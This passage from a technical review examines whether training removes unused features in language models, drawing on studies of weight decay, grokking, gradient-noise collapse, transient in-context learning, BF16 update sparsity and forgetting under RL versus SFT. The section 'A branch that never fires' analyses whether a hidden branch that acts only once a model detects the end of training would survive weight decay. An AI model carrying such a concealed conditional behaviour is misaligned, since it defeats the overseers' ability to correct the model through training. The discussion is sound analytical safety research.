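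Shrinkage matters less when it is uniform, because most language models normalise their activations, rescaling each activation vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it. If every feature vector in a layer halves in length, normalisation restores the original lengths. The effect of shrinkage therefore depends on how much an idle feature shrinks relative to the features in use, whose weights the gradient keeps rebuilding. Suppose an activation is the sum of a used and an idle feature vector at right angles, both of length 1. After normalisation to length 1, each contributes 0.71. If the idle vector then halves while the used one keeps its length, the idle feature contributes 0.45 and the used one 0.89.

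Normalisation also helps explain why developers use weight decay. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and got a lower final loss with decay than without it. They argue that this has little to do with simplifying the model. An Adam-like step of a given size turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so the effective learning rate is roughly the learning rate η divided by the length of the weight vector. When they trained without decay but matched the effective learning rate of the run with decay, the loss followed the same course, as long as they used full 32-bit precision. Decay therefore shrinks idle features and makes the gradient turn the others faster.

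In a short run, decay has little effect on a weight that receives gradients. Under Adam, each gradient step is up to about η in size, while decay moves a weight w by ηλw. With w = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the gradient step can be 500 times larger. Even if the gradient steps had random signs and mostly cancelled out, their total would exceed the total decay for the first 250,000 steps. Over a few thousand steps, interference is therefore a bigger threat than decay to any feature whose weights receive gradients from the task. If the model stores its weights in a 16-bit format, rounding may also cancel the decay entirely.

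Weight decay eventually removes reward-irrelevant features that the gradient leaves in place. In the earlier example with an encoding weight and a readout weight, it would shrink the leftover encoding to zero.

Developers can also aim the decay at the pretrained weights θ₀ instead of zero:

θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀)

If weights decay toward their starting values instead of zero, an idle weight stays where it was, and a weight displaced by interference moves back once the interference stops. This kind of decay restores silent features instead of erasing them, but it is just as slow at the same η and λ. The penalty on weight distance that Kaplan and colleagues found to be of little help works on the same principle.

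### A branch that never fires

Safety researchers have argued online about whether weight decay would remove hidden conditional behaviour. Suppose a model contains a branch that acts only if the model detects that training is over. The branch never fires in training, so the loss does not penalise it. One side argues that the branch's weights contribute nothing to the task, so decay will push them to zero, especially if the penalty is proportional to a weight's absolute size (L1) rather than its square (L2).

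In the long run, weight decay shrinks weights that serve only a reward-irrelevant branch toward zero. L2 decay removes a fixed fraction of each weight per step, so the weight never quite reaches zero. L1 decay subtracts the fixed amount ηλ, so a weight of 0.02 reaches zero after 200,000 steps if η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1. Either way, a reinforcement learning run of a few thousand steps ends long before the branch is gone.

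The other side replies that the branch may not have weights of its own. A model might have learned to work like an interpreter, with repeated units that each carry out one line of an internal program. The check for the end of training would be one more line in that program. Because of loops, it would run in different units for different inputs, and every unit would also do useful work. Sceptics object that some weights must store the program and determine where the check runs, and that these would decay too. They also doubt that gradient descent would find such an arrangement.

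Sharing weights protects the branch from decay only if training maintains the direction in weight space that the branch's output depends on. Suppose two weights start at w = (2, 0), with a single training input (1, 1) and a target of 2. The prediction is already right, and the silent input (1, −1) also has an output of 2. Decay shrinks the part of w that lies along (1, −1), while the gradient maintains the part along (1, 1). After one half-life the weights are about (1.5, 0.5). Eventually they are close to (1, 1), and the output for the silent input is close to zero, even though training used both weights throughout.

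A branch is safe from weight decay only if the task uses the directions in weight space that the branch depends on. Most of a general-purpose interpreter might meet this condition, but the line that contains the check would not. The same applies to harmless knowledge. The concept of permanence probably relies on many of the same weights as ordinary language, which the model uses even when it solves equations. But the link between "send" and "permanent" may depend on directions that algebra never uses.

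### How decay can remove a circuit that works

Decay can also remove a useful mechanism if another does the same job with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues showed this while trying to explain grokking, which Power and colleagues had described in 2021. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then begins to get the new ones right long after reaching perfect training accuracy.

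Varma and colleagues use "circuit" to mean an internal mechanism that turns inputs into output scores, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing up the scores of correct answers while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so an efficient circuit ends up stronger than an inefficient one. In grokking, the network learns the memorising circuit quickly. The general circuit develops more slowly but is more efficient, so it eventually replaces the memorising one.

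A simplified version of their model shows how complete the takeover can be. Suppose a general circuit of strength w_G and a memorising circuit of strength w_M both answer every training example correctly, and their strengths must add up to 1. In a network with κ layers, decay favours the split that minimises

w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M²

where P_G and P_M are the weight norms that the circuits need at full strength. Suppose P_M² is twice P_G². With one layer, the best split gives two thirds of the strength to the general circuit and one third to the memorising one. With two or more layers, the general circuit gets everything. The full model of Varma and colleagues likewise permits both outcomes, depending on κ.

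The amount of data determines which circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same output scores. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, but a circuit that has learned the general rule does not, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising needs less weight. Varma and colleagues checked the premise on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but networks that used the general rule did not.

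They then predicted a previously unreported phenomenon, ungrokking. They trained a network on all the sums until its test accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was below the critical size, test accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Final accuracy changed sharply with dataset size but was the same for every weight decay strength λ they tried. The theory predicts this too, since λ affects how strongly training favours small weights but not which circuit is more efficient. Nine further tasks gave similar results.

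Ungrokking is the clearest case of weight decay removing a working circuit. The second phase of training used only some of the original examples, so new material cannot have displaced the old skill. The general circuit was active on every remaining example and produced the correct answer each time. Memorization still replaced it, because the network could store the few remaining answers with smaller weights. An irrelevant feature is even more vulnerable to decay because it does nothing to lower the loss, so no gradient opposes its decay.

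However, these results describe networks trained to convergence. In a related experiment with datasets just above the critical size, some runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, while the reinforcement learning run in *Rate or Fate?* lasted only two epochs. Ungrokking also requires a model to learn a narrower substitute for the existing skill, such as memorised answers to a small set of problems, and a model has limited opportunity to do this in a few passes over thousands of problems.

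Varma and colleagues acknowledge that weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking sometimes happens without it, though more slowly. Something else must also favour efficient circuits, and they suspect that gradient descent itself does.

### Gradient noise that draws neurons to zero

Gradient noise can remove neurons even without weight decay. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) begin by observing that training cannot revive a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Most common activation functions output zero for an input of zero, so such a neuron contributes nothing and receives no gradient from any example. Similarly, two neurons with identical weights stay identical because they receive the same gradients.

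Random batches can push a neuron's weights towards zero. Near zero, the gradient noise is roughly proportional to the size of the weights. If each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one step up and one step down leave the weight at 0.75 of its original value. A typical sequence of steps therefore shrinks the weight towards zero.

In continuous time, with the noise written as a random process B, this becomes

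dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB

where μ is the growth rate due to the average gradient and ζ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so the weight collapses if μ < ζ²/2. For a general loss L in one dimension, Chen and colleagues derive the condition

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

D measures the variance of the noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. L″(0) is negative if the loss falls as the weight grows. Strong enough noise can therefore hold a weight at zero even where the average gradient pushes it away.

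Chen and colleagues also apply this to a single neuron, w₂σ(w₁x), trained on labels with added noise of amplitude ζ. Collapse occurs if

σ′(0)·η·ζ²/2 > |Σ_k x_k y_k| / Σ_k x_k²

The right side measures how well the input x predicts the target y. It is close to zero for an active but uninformative feature, so even slight noise is enough. The theorem excludes silent features, which have x_k = 0 on every example. This mechanism does not affect them because they have no gradient and therefore no gradient noise.

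The condition determines where the weights end up but not how quickly they get there. In the single-neuron example with an uninformative input, the logarithm of the weights falls at each step by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate, η². Lowering η from 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used in one of their experiments, to 10⁻⁶ would slow the collapse by a factor of ten billion.

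The collapse occurs because gradient noise near zero shrinks in proportion to the weights. Adam rescales the gradients, which removes this proportionality. The theory is for plain stochastic gradient descent, so it cannot be applied directly to fine-tuning language models.

Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for a million steps. Several layers ended up with large groups of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights were almost identical. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Changes in batch size had less regular effects, which the simple form of the theory does not explain.

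The researchers also varied how long VGG-16 and a ResNet trained at a high learning rate before the rate dropped to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but training longer at the high rate kept reducing the number of independent neurons, and accuracy after the drop was higher. Their analysis of a linear network suggests this happens because noise at the high rate shrinks the weights that encode weak patterns in the data, and the closer those weights get to zero, the longer they take to grow back after the drop.

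These experiments show that noise can simplify a network long after its loss has stopped changing. However, Chen and colleagues measured duplicate and vanishing neurons and did not test whether the network had lost particular features. Two neurons that become identical may still encode a feature that both carried before. The experiments also did not include transformers, though Chen and colleagues expect much of the theory to apply to them.

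### In-context learning that appears and fades

Long training can also make a transformer lose in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, gave a 12-layer transformer sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. The prompt always contained other images of the same character with the right label, so the model could copy the label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

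The model was tested on prompts with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, to find out which strategy it was using. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and then slowly declined towards chance, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy reached its peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

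Deeper models did not retain the ability better, but wider models lost it more slowly, as did models trained on more kinds of character. This suggests that copying and memorising compete for space. To check this, Singh and colleagues trained models on data that required one strategy or the other. Extra width consistently helped memorising but not copying, so its benefit in the main experiment probably came from reduced competition.

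With moderate weight decay, in-context learning no longer faded over the period tested, which is the opposite of what the pruning account might suggest. Decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the fading, but decay on the MLP layers or the image encoder helped to preserve the ability. Earlier work locates much of a transformer's memorised information in the MLP layers, so decay apparently protected copying from context by penalising the memorisation that competes with it. This agrees with the circuit efficiency account, and Varma and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Very strong weight decay brought the fading back.

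In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers and examined its mechanism. A mixed strategy replaced copying. The model had memorised which label belongs to which character, but it used this knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt.

The two strategies shared most of their second layer. To show this, the researchers combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, and each hybrid network behaved almost as the original had at that earlier stage. The first layer had changed. Its attention heads initially passed information from each image to the label after it, which copying requires, but later attended mainly to their own positions. Half of the copying circuit therefore remained after the ability had disappeared,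 but it was now part of another strategy.

This also helps explain why copying appears at all if the network eventually stops using it. Copying develops faster than the mixed strategy and uses a second layer that both strategies need. A network trained on data that only copying could solve got stuck for a long time, but one that started with the second layer from a finished run learned copying quickly.

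The mixed strategy replaces copying because copying is slightly worse at the task. Copying has to match the new image to a different drawing of the same character, whereas the mixed strategy relies on a fixed association. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by putting an exact copy of the final image in the prompt, which makes matching easy. In-context learning then persisted in the small model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model.

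Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, which does not depend on the details of attention heads. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, they trained transformers to infer linear rules from the examples in a prompt, drawing the rules from a fixed list. When the list was of intermediate length, the models first approached ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, and then specialised in the rules on the list.

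Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They draw on a Bayesian theory in which the preferred solution after n examples minimises approximately

nL + c·log n

where L is a solution's loss and c its complexity. Suppose the specialised solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 but a complexity that is higher by 50. The general solution is preferable until about 670,000 examples, and the specialised one after that. The theory is about Bayesian inference, so its application to gradient descent is an analogy, but the researchers' estimates of complexity in the trained transformers supported it.

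*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also argues for a general explanation, since the same kind of fading occurs in a one-layer transformer that never develops the usual copying circuit. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats the general solution as a rough approximation of the memorising one. A model passes through this approximation on its way to memorising its training tasks because it learns the simple parts of the solution first. On this view, the general ability fades because the model keeps refining what it has learned, without any separate force removing it.

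In all these accounts, the fading ability competes with an alternative that does better on the training data. Training on algebra provides no such alternative to the knowledge that a sent email cannot be recalled, so these results give no direct reason to expect that knowledge to fade. They do suggest a risk to skills that the reward depends on, because training may replace a general method with one that works only on the training problems. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they note that natural text has many rare items, a property that delayed the fading in their experiments.

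## How reinforcement learning moves a language model's weights

The simplest test for neglect is to compare a model's weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for ten language models and seven algorithms. The share of weights that training left unchanged, called the update sparsity, was between 68.5% and 96.0% after reinforcement learning but only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, and 86% of its weights were unchanged.

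This looks like direct support for passive neglect, since a model that keeps most of its weights should also keep most of what it had already learned. Mukherjee and colleagues also showed that the unchanged weights contributed little to learning the task. After a run with the PRIME algorithm, they repeated the training from the same starting model but froze every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model matched the first on 90.5% of all weights and scored slightly higher on a mathematics test (72.2% against 69.8%).

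Later work confirmed that many weights stay the same but disputed the reason. Almost none of those weights have zero gradients, whereas all of them would if the reward did not depend on them.

### Counting unchanged weights

Most language models compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with seven stored fraction bits. It has 128 values between each power of two and the next, so larger numbers have wider gaps between them. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and about 0.06 between 8 and 16.

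Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, whatever their size. Under this rule, a weight smaller than about 0.002 can move to the next BF16 value and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a relative threshold instead, under which two BF16 values are equal only if their stored bits are identical. They applied it to released models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check scores the answers. Between 36% and 92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. The table shows some of their results.

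| Starting model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO on code | 45.5% and 52.5% (two models) |
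| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on mathematics | 91.7% |

The choice of measure affects the results considerably. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) returned to the fixed threshold and reported 77.4% for the mathematics model in the table and 70.3% for one of the code models, compared with Zhu and colleagues' 53.8% and 45.5%. Small weights can hardly explain the whole difference. Only about 5% of weights in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, are below 0.0016, so the two groups' procedures probably also differed in some other way.

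The contrast with SFT is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. Wu and colleagues found that one SFT model kept 60% of its weights unchanged, while one model trained by reinforcement learning kept only 47% unchanged.

### One weight under rounding

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, and measured the gradients and weights at every step. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value.

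Rounding explains this. Usually, the optimiser updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and the model computes with a copy rounded to BF16. A typical Adam step changes a weight by about the learning rate, here 3 × 10⁻⁶, but a change to a weight w normally has to exceed about |w|/256 to appear in the BF16 copy. Only weights with an absolute value below about 0.0008 are therefore likely to change in that copy in a single step. In all five models, roughly 95% or more of the weights are above that threshold.

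Near a weight of 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.000061 apart, so the rounded weight changes once the master copy has moved by half that distance, or 0.0000305. The table's figures apply when the master copy starts exactly on a BF16 value and every step has the full size and the same sign.

| Steps | Change in the 32-bit copy | Change in the BF16 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000030 | 0 |
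| 11 | 0.000033 | 0.000061 |
| 30 | 0.000090 | 0.000061 |
| 31 | 0.000093 | 0.000122 |

The first visible change comes at step 11 (Miahi and Belilovsky estimate about 13 from the rougher |w|/256 rule). Without the 32-bit copy, each step would round back to the starting value and the weight would never move. A weight of 0.04 needs 41 steps because the gaps between representable values are four times as wide in its range.

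Gradients rarely keep the same sign for that long. If the signs were random, the updates would mostly cancel out, and the weight of 0.01 would need about 100 steps to reach the boundary. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it would need about 930 steps.

Over eight steps, more than 98% of the BF16 weights stayed the same. If each step had changed a different 1%, only about 92% would have stayed the same. So many of the visible changes must occur repeatedly in the same weights, presumably the small ones and those whose master copy is near a rounding boundary.

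Two other experiments confirm that the sparsity depends on numerical precision. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates would exceed the threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. In *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), models trained entirely in 32-bit precision performed identically but had no sparsity. Most weights that look unchanged in BF16 have therefore moved slightly.

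Rounding can also protect an idle weight from weight decay. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay strength of 0.01, as in one of the recipes described earlier, each step should shrink an idle weight by one part in 100 million. Even 32-bit precision rounds away relative changes below about three parts in 100 million, so the weight would not shrink.

### Familiar data or a low learning rate

Mukherjee and colleagues had proposed another cause: reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it already tends to give. A KL penalty and gradient clipping, which are meant to limit how far a model moves, made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with them and 68.8% without them. The training data mattered much more. SFT on a filtered set of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, but DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred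 and rejected answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

These comparisons draw partly on released models, whose learning rates may differ. Reinforcement learning generally uses lower learning rates than SFT because large updates make it unstable, and in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ caused problems. A lower rate alone would produce more rounding and therefore more sparsity.

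The two explanations are compatible. Imitating unfamiliar answers may push a weight in the same direction for many steps, while training on familiar answers may produce pushes that mostly cancel. Rounding would then hide the small total change from training on familiar answers. None of these studies varied the learning rate and the source of the answers independently, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

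### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the changes look sparse, but argue that it does not explain where the visible changes occur. They compared five models that different teams had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In a middle layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns, and similar stripes appeared in Llama and Mistral models.

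Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. The first, the KL anchor, limits the size of each step. The model learns from answers it has just written, so an update changes the probability of answers it already gives rather than pulling it towards a distant target. Common algorithms also clip the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, which limits the change even without a KL penalty.

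A limit on the change in outputs implies a limit on the change in weights. Let K be the largest KL divergence that one step can cause, and let μ be the smallest curvature among the directions the step uses, where curvature measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the weights. For small steps, the length of the update Δ then satisfies approximately

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which determines where such a step goes. For the same change in outputs, updates can move the weights further in directions of low curvature. If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, a step along it can be only a tenth as long.

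Pretrained weight matrices also have a strong internal structure. Each matrix stretches some activation directions much more than others. These are its principal directions, and the amount of stretching along each one is a singular value. An update ΔW can change any singular value by at most ‖ΔW‖, the most that the update itself stretches any direction. The angle θ by which it rotates the k strongest directions satisfies

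sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖/γ_k

where γ_k is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next. If the two strongest directions have singular values of 10 and 8 and the update has size 0.1, the strongest direction turns by no more than about 3 degrees.

The third gate is precision. BF16 rounding hides small changes, so the bias in where the larger ones fall becomes visible as sparsity.

The theory's bounds are sound, but they do not by themselves distinguish reinforcement learning from other training, because they hold for any small update, including a small step of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They also limit only a single step, and a training run has thousands. The evidence that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions therefore comes mainly from experiments.

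In one comparison, SFT and reinforcement learning brought Qwen3-14B-Base to similar performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the singular values or principal directions of the model's weight matrices, while SFT changed both considerably. Reinforcement learning also left the singular values nearly unchanged in agents trained to search the web, shop online or repair software.

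Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They approximated each matrix using only its strongest directions, and labeled the weights at the approximation's largest entries as principal weights. Visible updates fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights need bigger changes to survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap with the updates fell further, as one would expect from rounding.

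The results of a test with adapters are harder to explain by rounding. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its small additions to the weight matrices along the principal directions. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, PiSSA did not clearly outperform LoRA, and at higher learning rates its training often collapsed early. Updating weights along the principal directions seems to destabilise this kind of training.

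Another experiment altered the geometry directly. The researchers rotated some attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and reordered the attention heads in one of those layers, without changing the function the model computed. After training, the updates in those two layers overlapped with those of an unaltered run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in all other layers stayed high. The location of the updates must therefore depend on the particular pretrained weights. However, a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and reordering heads moves their weights to new positions, so the test does not separate the effect of curvature from that of rounding.

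### Longer training changes more weights

If small changes build up in a 32-bit copy, update sparsity should fall as training continues. Wu and colleagues confirmed this using checkpoints of one- and four-billion-parameter models trained with the PPO algorithm. Sparsity fell gradually, while accuracy fluctuated. Mukherjee and colleagues had also seen sparsity fall in their PRIME run, although the decline slowed as sparsity approached 80%.

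Among the reinforcement learning models that Zhu and colleagues measured, those from ProRL had the smallest share of unchanged weights. ProRL trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 3,000 steps, and its two models kept 38.4% and 36.3% of their weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for three other models trained from the same starting point. ProRL also used a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles and instruction following, so the length of training may not be the only reason for the difference.

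A rough calculation gives a similar result. After 3,000 steps with random signs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight would typically have moved by 0.000055, which is enough to visibly change a weight of 0.01 but not one of 0.04. The share of unchanged weights would then depend largely on their sizes. The number of steps does not determine this share on its own, since 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, at least by the fixed threshold.

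Wu and colleagues also found that two models trained separately from the same starting point changed in nearly perpendicular directions in almost every layer, even though Zhu and colleagues had found that such runs tend to change the same weights. Both results can be true if rounding lets the same small weights change in every run, but each run moves them in a different direction.

Because of these differences, merging two SFT models improved their accuracy on school mathematics problems, but merging two models trained by reinforcement learning lowered it below the average of the two. This suggests that any incidental damage to reward-irrelevant features may vary from run to run, because separate runs move the shared weights in unrelated directions.

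### Forgetting and distance on the new task

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and performance on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while the old ones stayed nearly constant. SFT reached similar levels on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

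To find out why, the researchers built an experiment small enough to run to convergence. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of digits and of clothing. It then trained only on digits, this time to indicate whether each was even or odd. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Reinforcement learning left the choice among correct answers open, while SFT prescribed a particular mixture of them. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

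The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model's outputs and the new model's, measured on the new task alone. A single curve fitted the results of both methods (R² = 0.96). The relationship also held in the language models, but it was weaker (R² = 0.71).

The researchers then tested whether the distance mattered more than the algorithm. For the digit task, they could calculate the mixture of correct answers closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on this mixture caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

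The earlier example of a model that gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 shows why a model that learns from its own answers stays close to its original distribution. If we discard its wrong answers, the correct ones have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. If every demonstration uses the second answer, imitation leads to a distribution that also earns the full reward but has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

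Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution of this kind. They call this RL's Razor. Real training may not end exactly there, because of the drift between equally good answers described earlier. The theorem also defines closeness by the divergence from the new model to the old one, but the divergence from the old model to the new one predicts forgetting best.

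Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that might explain the shorter distance. It is on-policy, meaning that it trains on the current model's answers, and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the science task and found that the source of the answers was the deciding factor. A method that used only the current model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like SFT.

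### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and tested it on the other two as well as on mathematics and two sets of safety tests. GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT on a larger model's answers. It also caused less forgetting than SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, even when both methods improved the new skill by similar amounts.

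The result was surprising because one would expect a model to lose old behaviour more readily under reinforcement learning than under SFT. SFT and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty correspond to minimising KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT spreads the model's probability over everything in the data, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on answers that earn a reward.

Chen and colleagues tested this intuition in a simulation where one bell curve represents the old knowledge and another the new task. They measured retention as the overlap between the model's distribution and the old curve, from 0 to 1. The intuition was right when the model was itself a single bell curve. Gaining 0.9 in overlap with the new task reduced the old overlap by 0.64 under imitation and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning.

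A model made of two bell curves gave the opposite result. For the same gain, imitation lost 0.12 of the old overlap, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. Reinforcement learning moved the spare curve onto the new task, whereas imitation first stretched that curve and then drew probability away from the old one. A language model with many separate behaviours is probably more like this second case, but the simulation assumes that old and new are separate, which may not be true in a network with shared weights.

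In the language models, removing the KL penalty made little difference to the trade-off, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Fresh data helped much more. SFT on answers that the model wrote before training still caused considerable forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially, so the answers evidently need to come from a recent version of the model.

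Learning rates also complicate this comparison. SFT on the starting model's own answers needed a rate of 10⁻⁴ to reach a high score on the new task. At 10⁻⁵ the model forgot less but did not reach the same score, even with more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues partly address this by comparing the best trade-offs across many settings.

It is unclear why KL divergence on the new task should predict the loss of other skills. Shenfeld and colleagues mention interference and limited capacity as possible reasons but test neither. KL divergence cannot directly measure damage to a silent feature, because the feature is inactive on the prompts used to calculate it. Training that changes the outputs more may also change shared weights more. If so, a small KL divergence would make interference less likely, but a particular feature could still be lost.

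### Unchanged weights and unchanged features

In the digit experiment, how far the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly. Three measures of that distance gave R² values between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in internal activations did little better, at 0.52 to 0.55. Some models forgot after only small weight changes, while others did not forget even though their weights had moved a long way.

Zhu and colleagues rotated a model's attention matrices, which changed many individual weights but left the model's outputs identical. The intervention would have looked large from the number of changed weights, even though the model had lost nothing.

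A sparse update can also affect many features. Mukherjee and colleagues found changed weights in nearly every matrix, and the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. An update therefore changed a matrix's output for almost every activation direction, though the change may have been tiny for many of them. If 20% of the weights change in a matrix with 4,096 inputs, each output neuron has on average about 820 changed weights. A feature spread across many inputs will almost certainly pass through some of them.

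Dense gradients are also consistent with neglect. In the earlier example with data along (2, 1), both of a neuron's weights have a non-zero gradient, yet plain gradient descent leaves its response to a silent feature along (1, −2) unchanged. Rounding breaks this guarantee, as Adam does. Suppose the weights are 0.001 and 0.04 and an update adds 0.00002 to the first and 0.00001 to the second. In exact arithmetic, the effects of these changes on the neuron's response to the silent feature cancel out. In BF16, however, the first weight changes but the second rounds back to its previous value. Because half the weights stay fixed, the effects no longer cancel, and the response shifts by about 0.00002.

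## What fine-tuned models have kept and lost

Researchers cannot tell what a model still represents by counting changed weights, so they have also compared models' features and answers before and after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained two versions of each starting model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with GRPO and one with SFT. The SFT version imitated worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and only solutions with correct final answers were kept. Each version went through the problems once.

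The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and on three tests of everyday and scientific knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 | 41.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 37.0 |
| after reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, original | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 | 36.0 |
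| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| after reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 | 39.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost 47.5 points on CommonsenseQA after SFT and 1.5 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also produced the better mathematics scores, so the smaller loss was not a result of the model learning less.

However, these scores may understate the models' knowledge. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing earns about 20%, and Qwen3-4B-Base did no better than that before fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised its score to 50.5%. Mathematics problems contain very little information about everyday life, so the original model must have had knowledge that its score did not reflect. The drop to 30.1% after SFT could likewise have happened without a loss of knowledge.

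The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. The learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶), and Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates alone can increase forgetting. The two methods also used training solutions from different models.

### Shared, new and missing features

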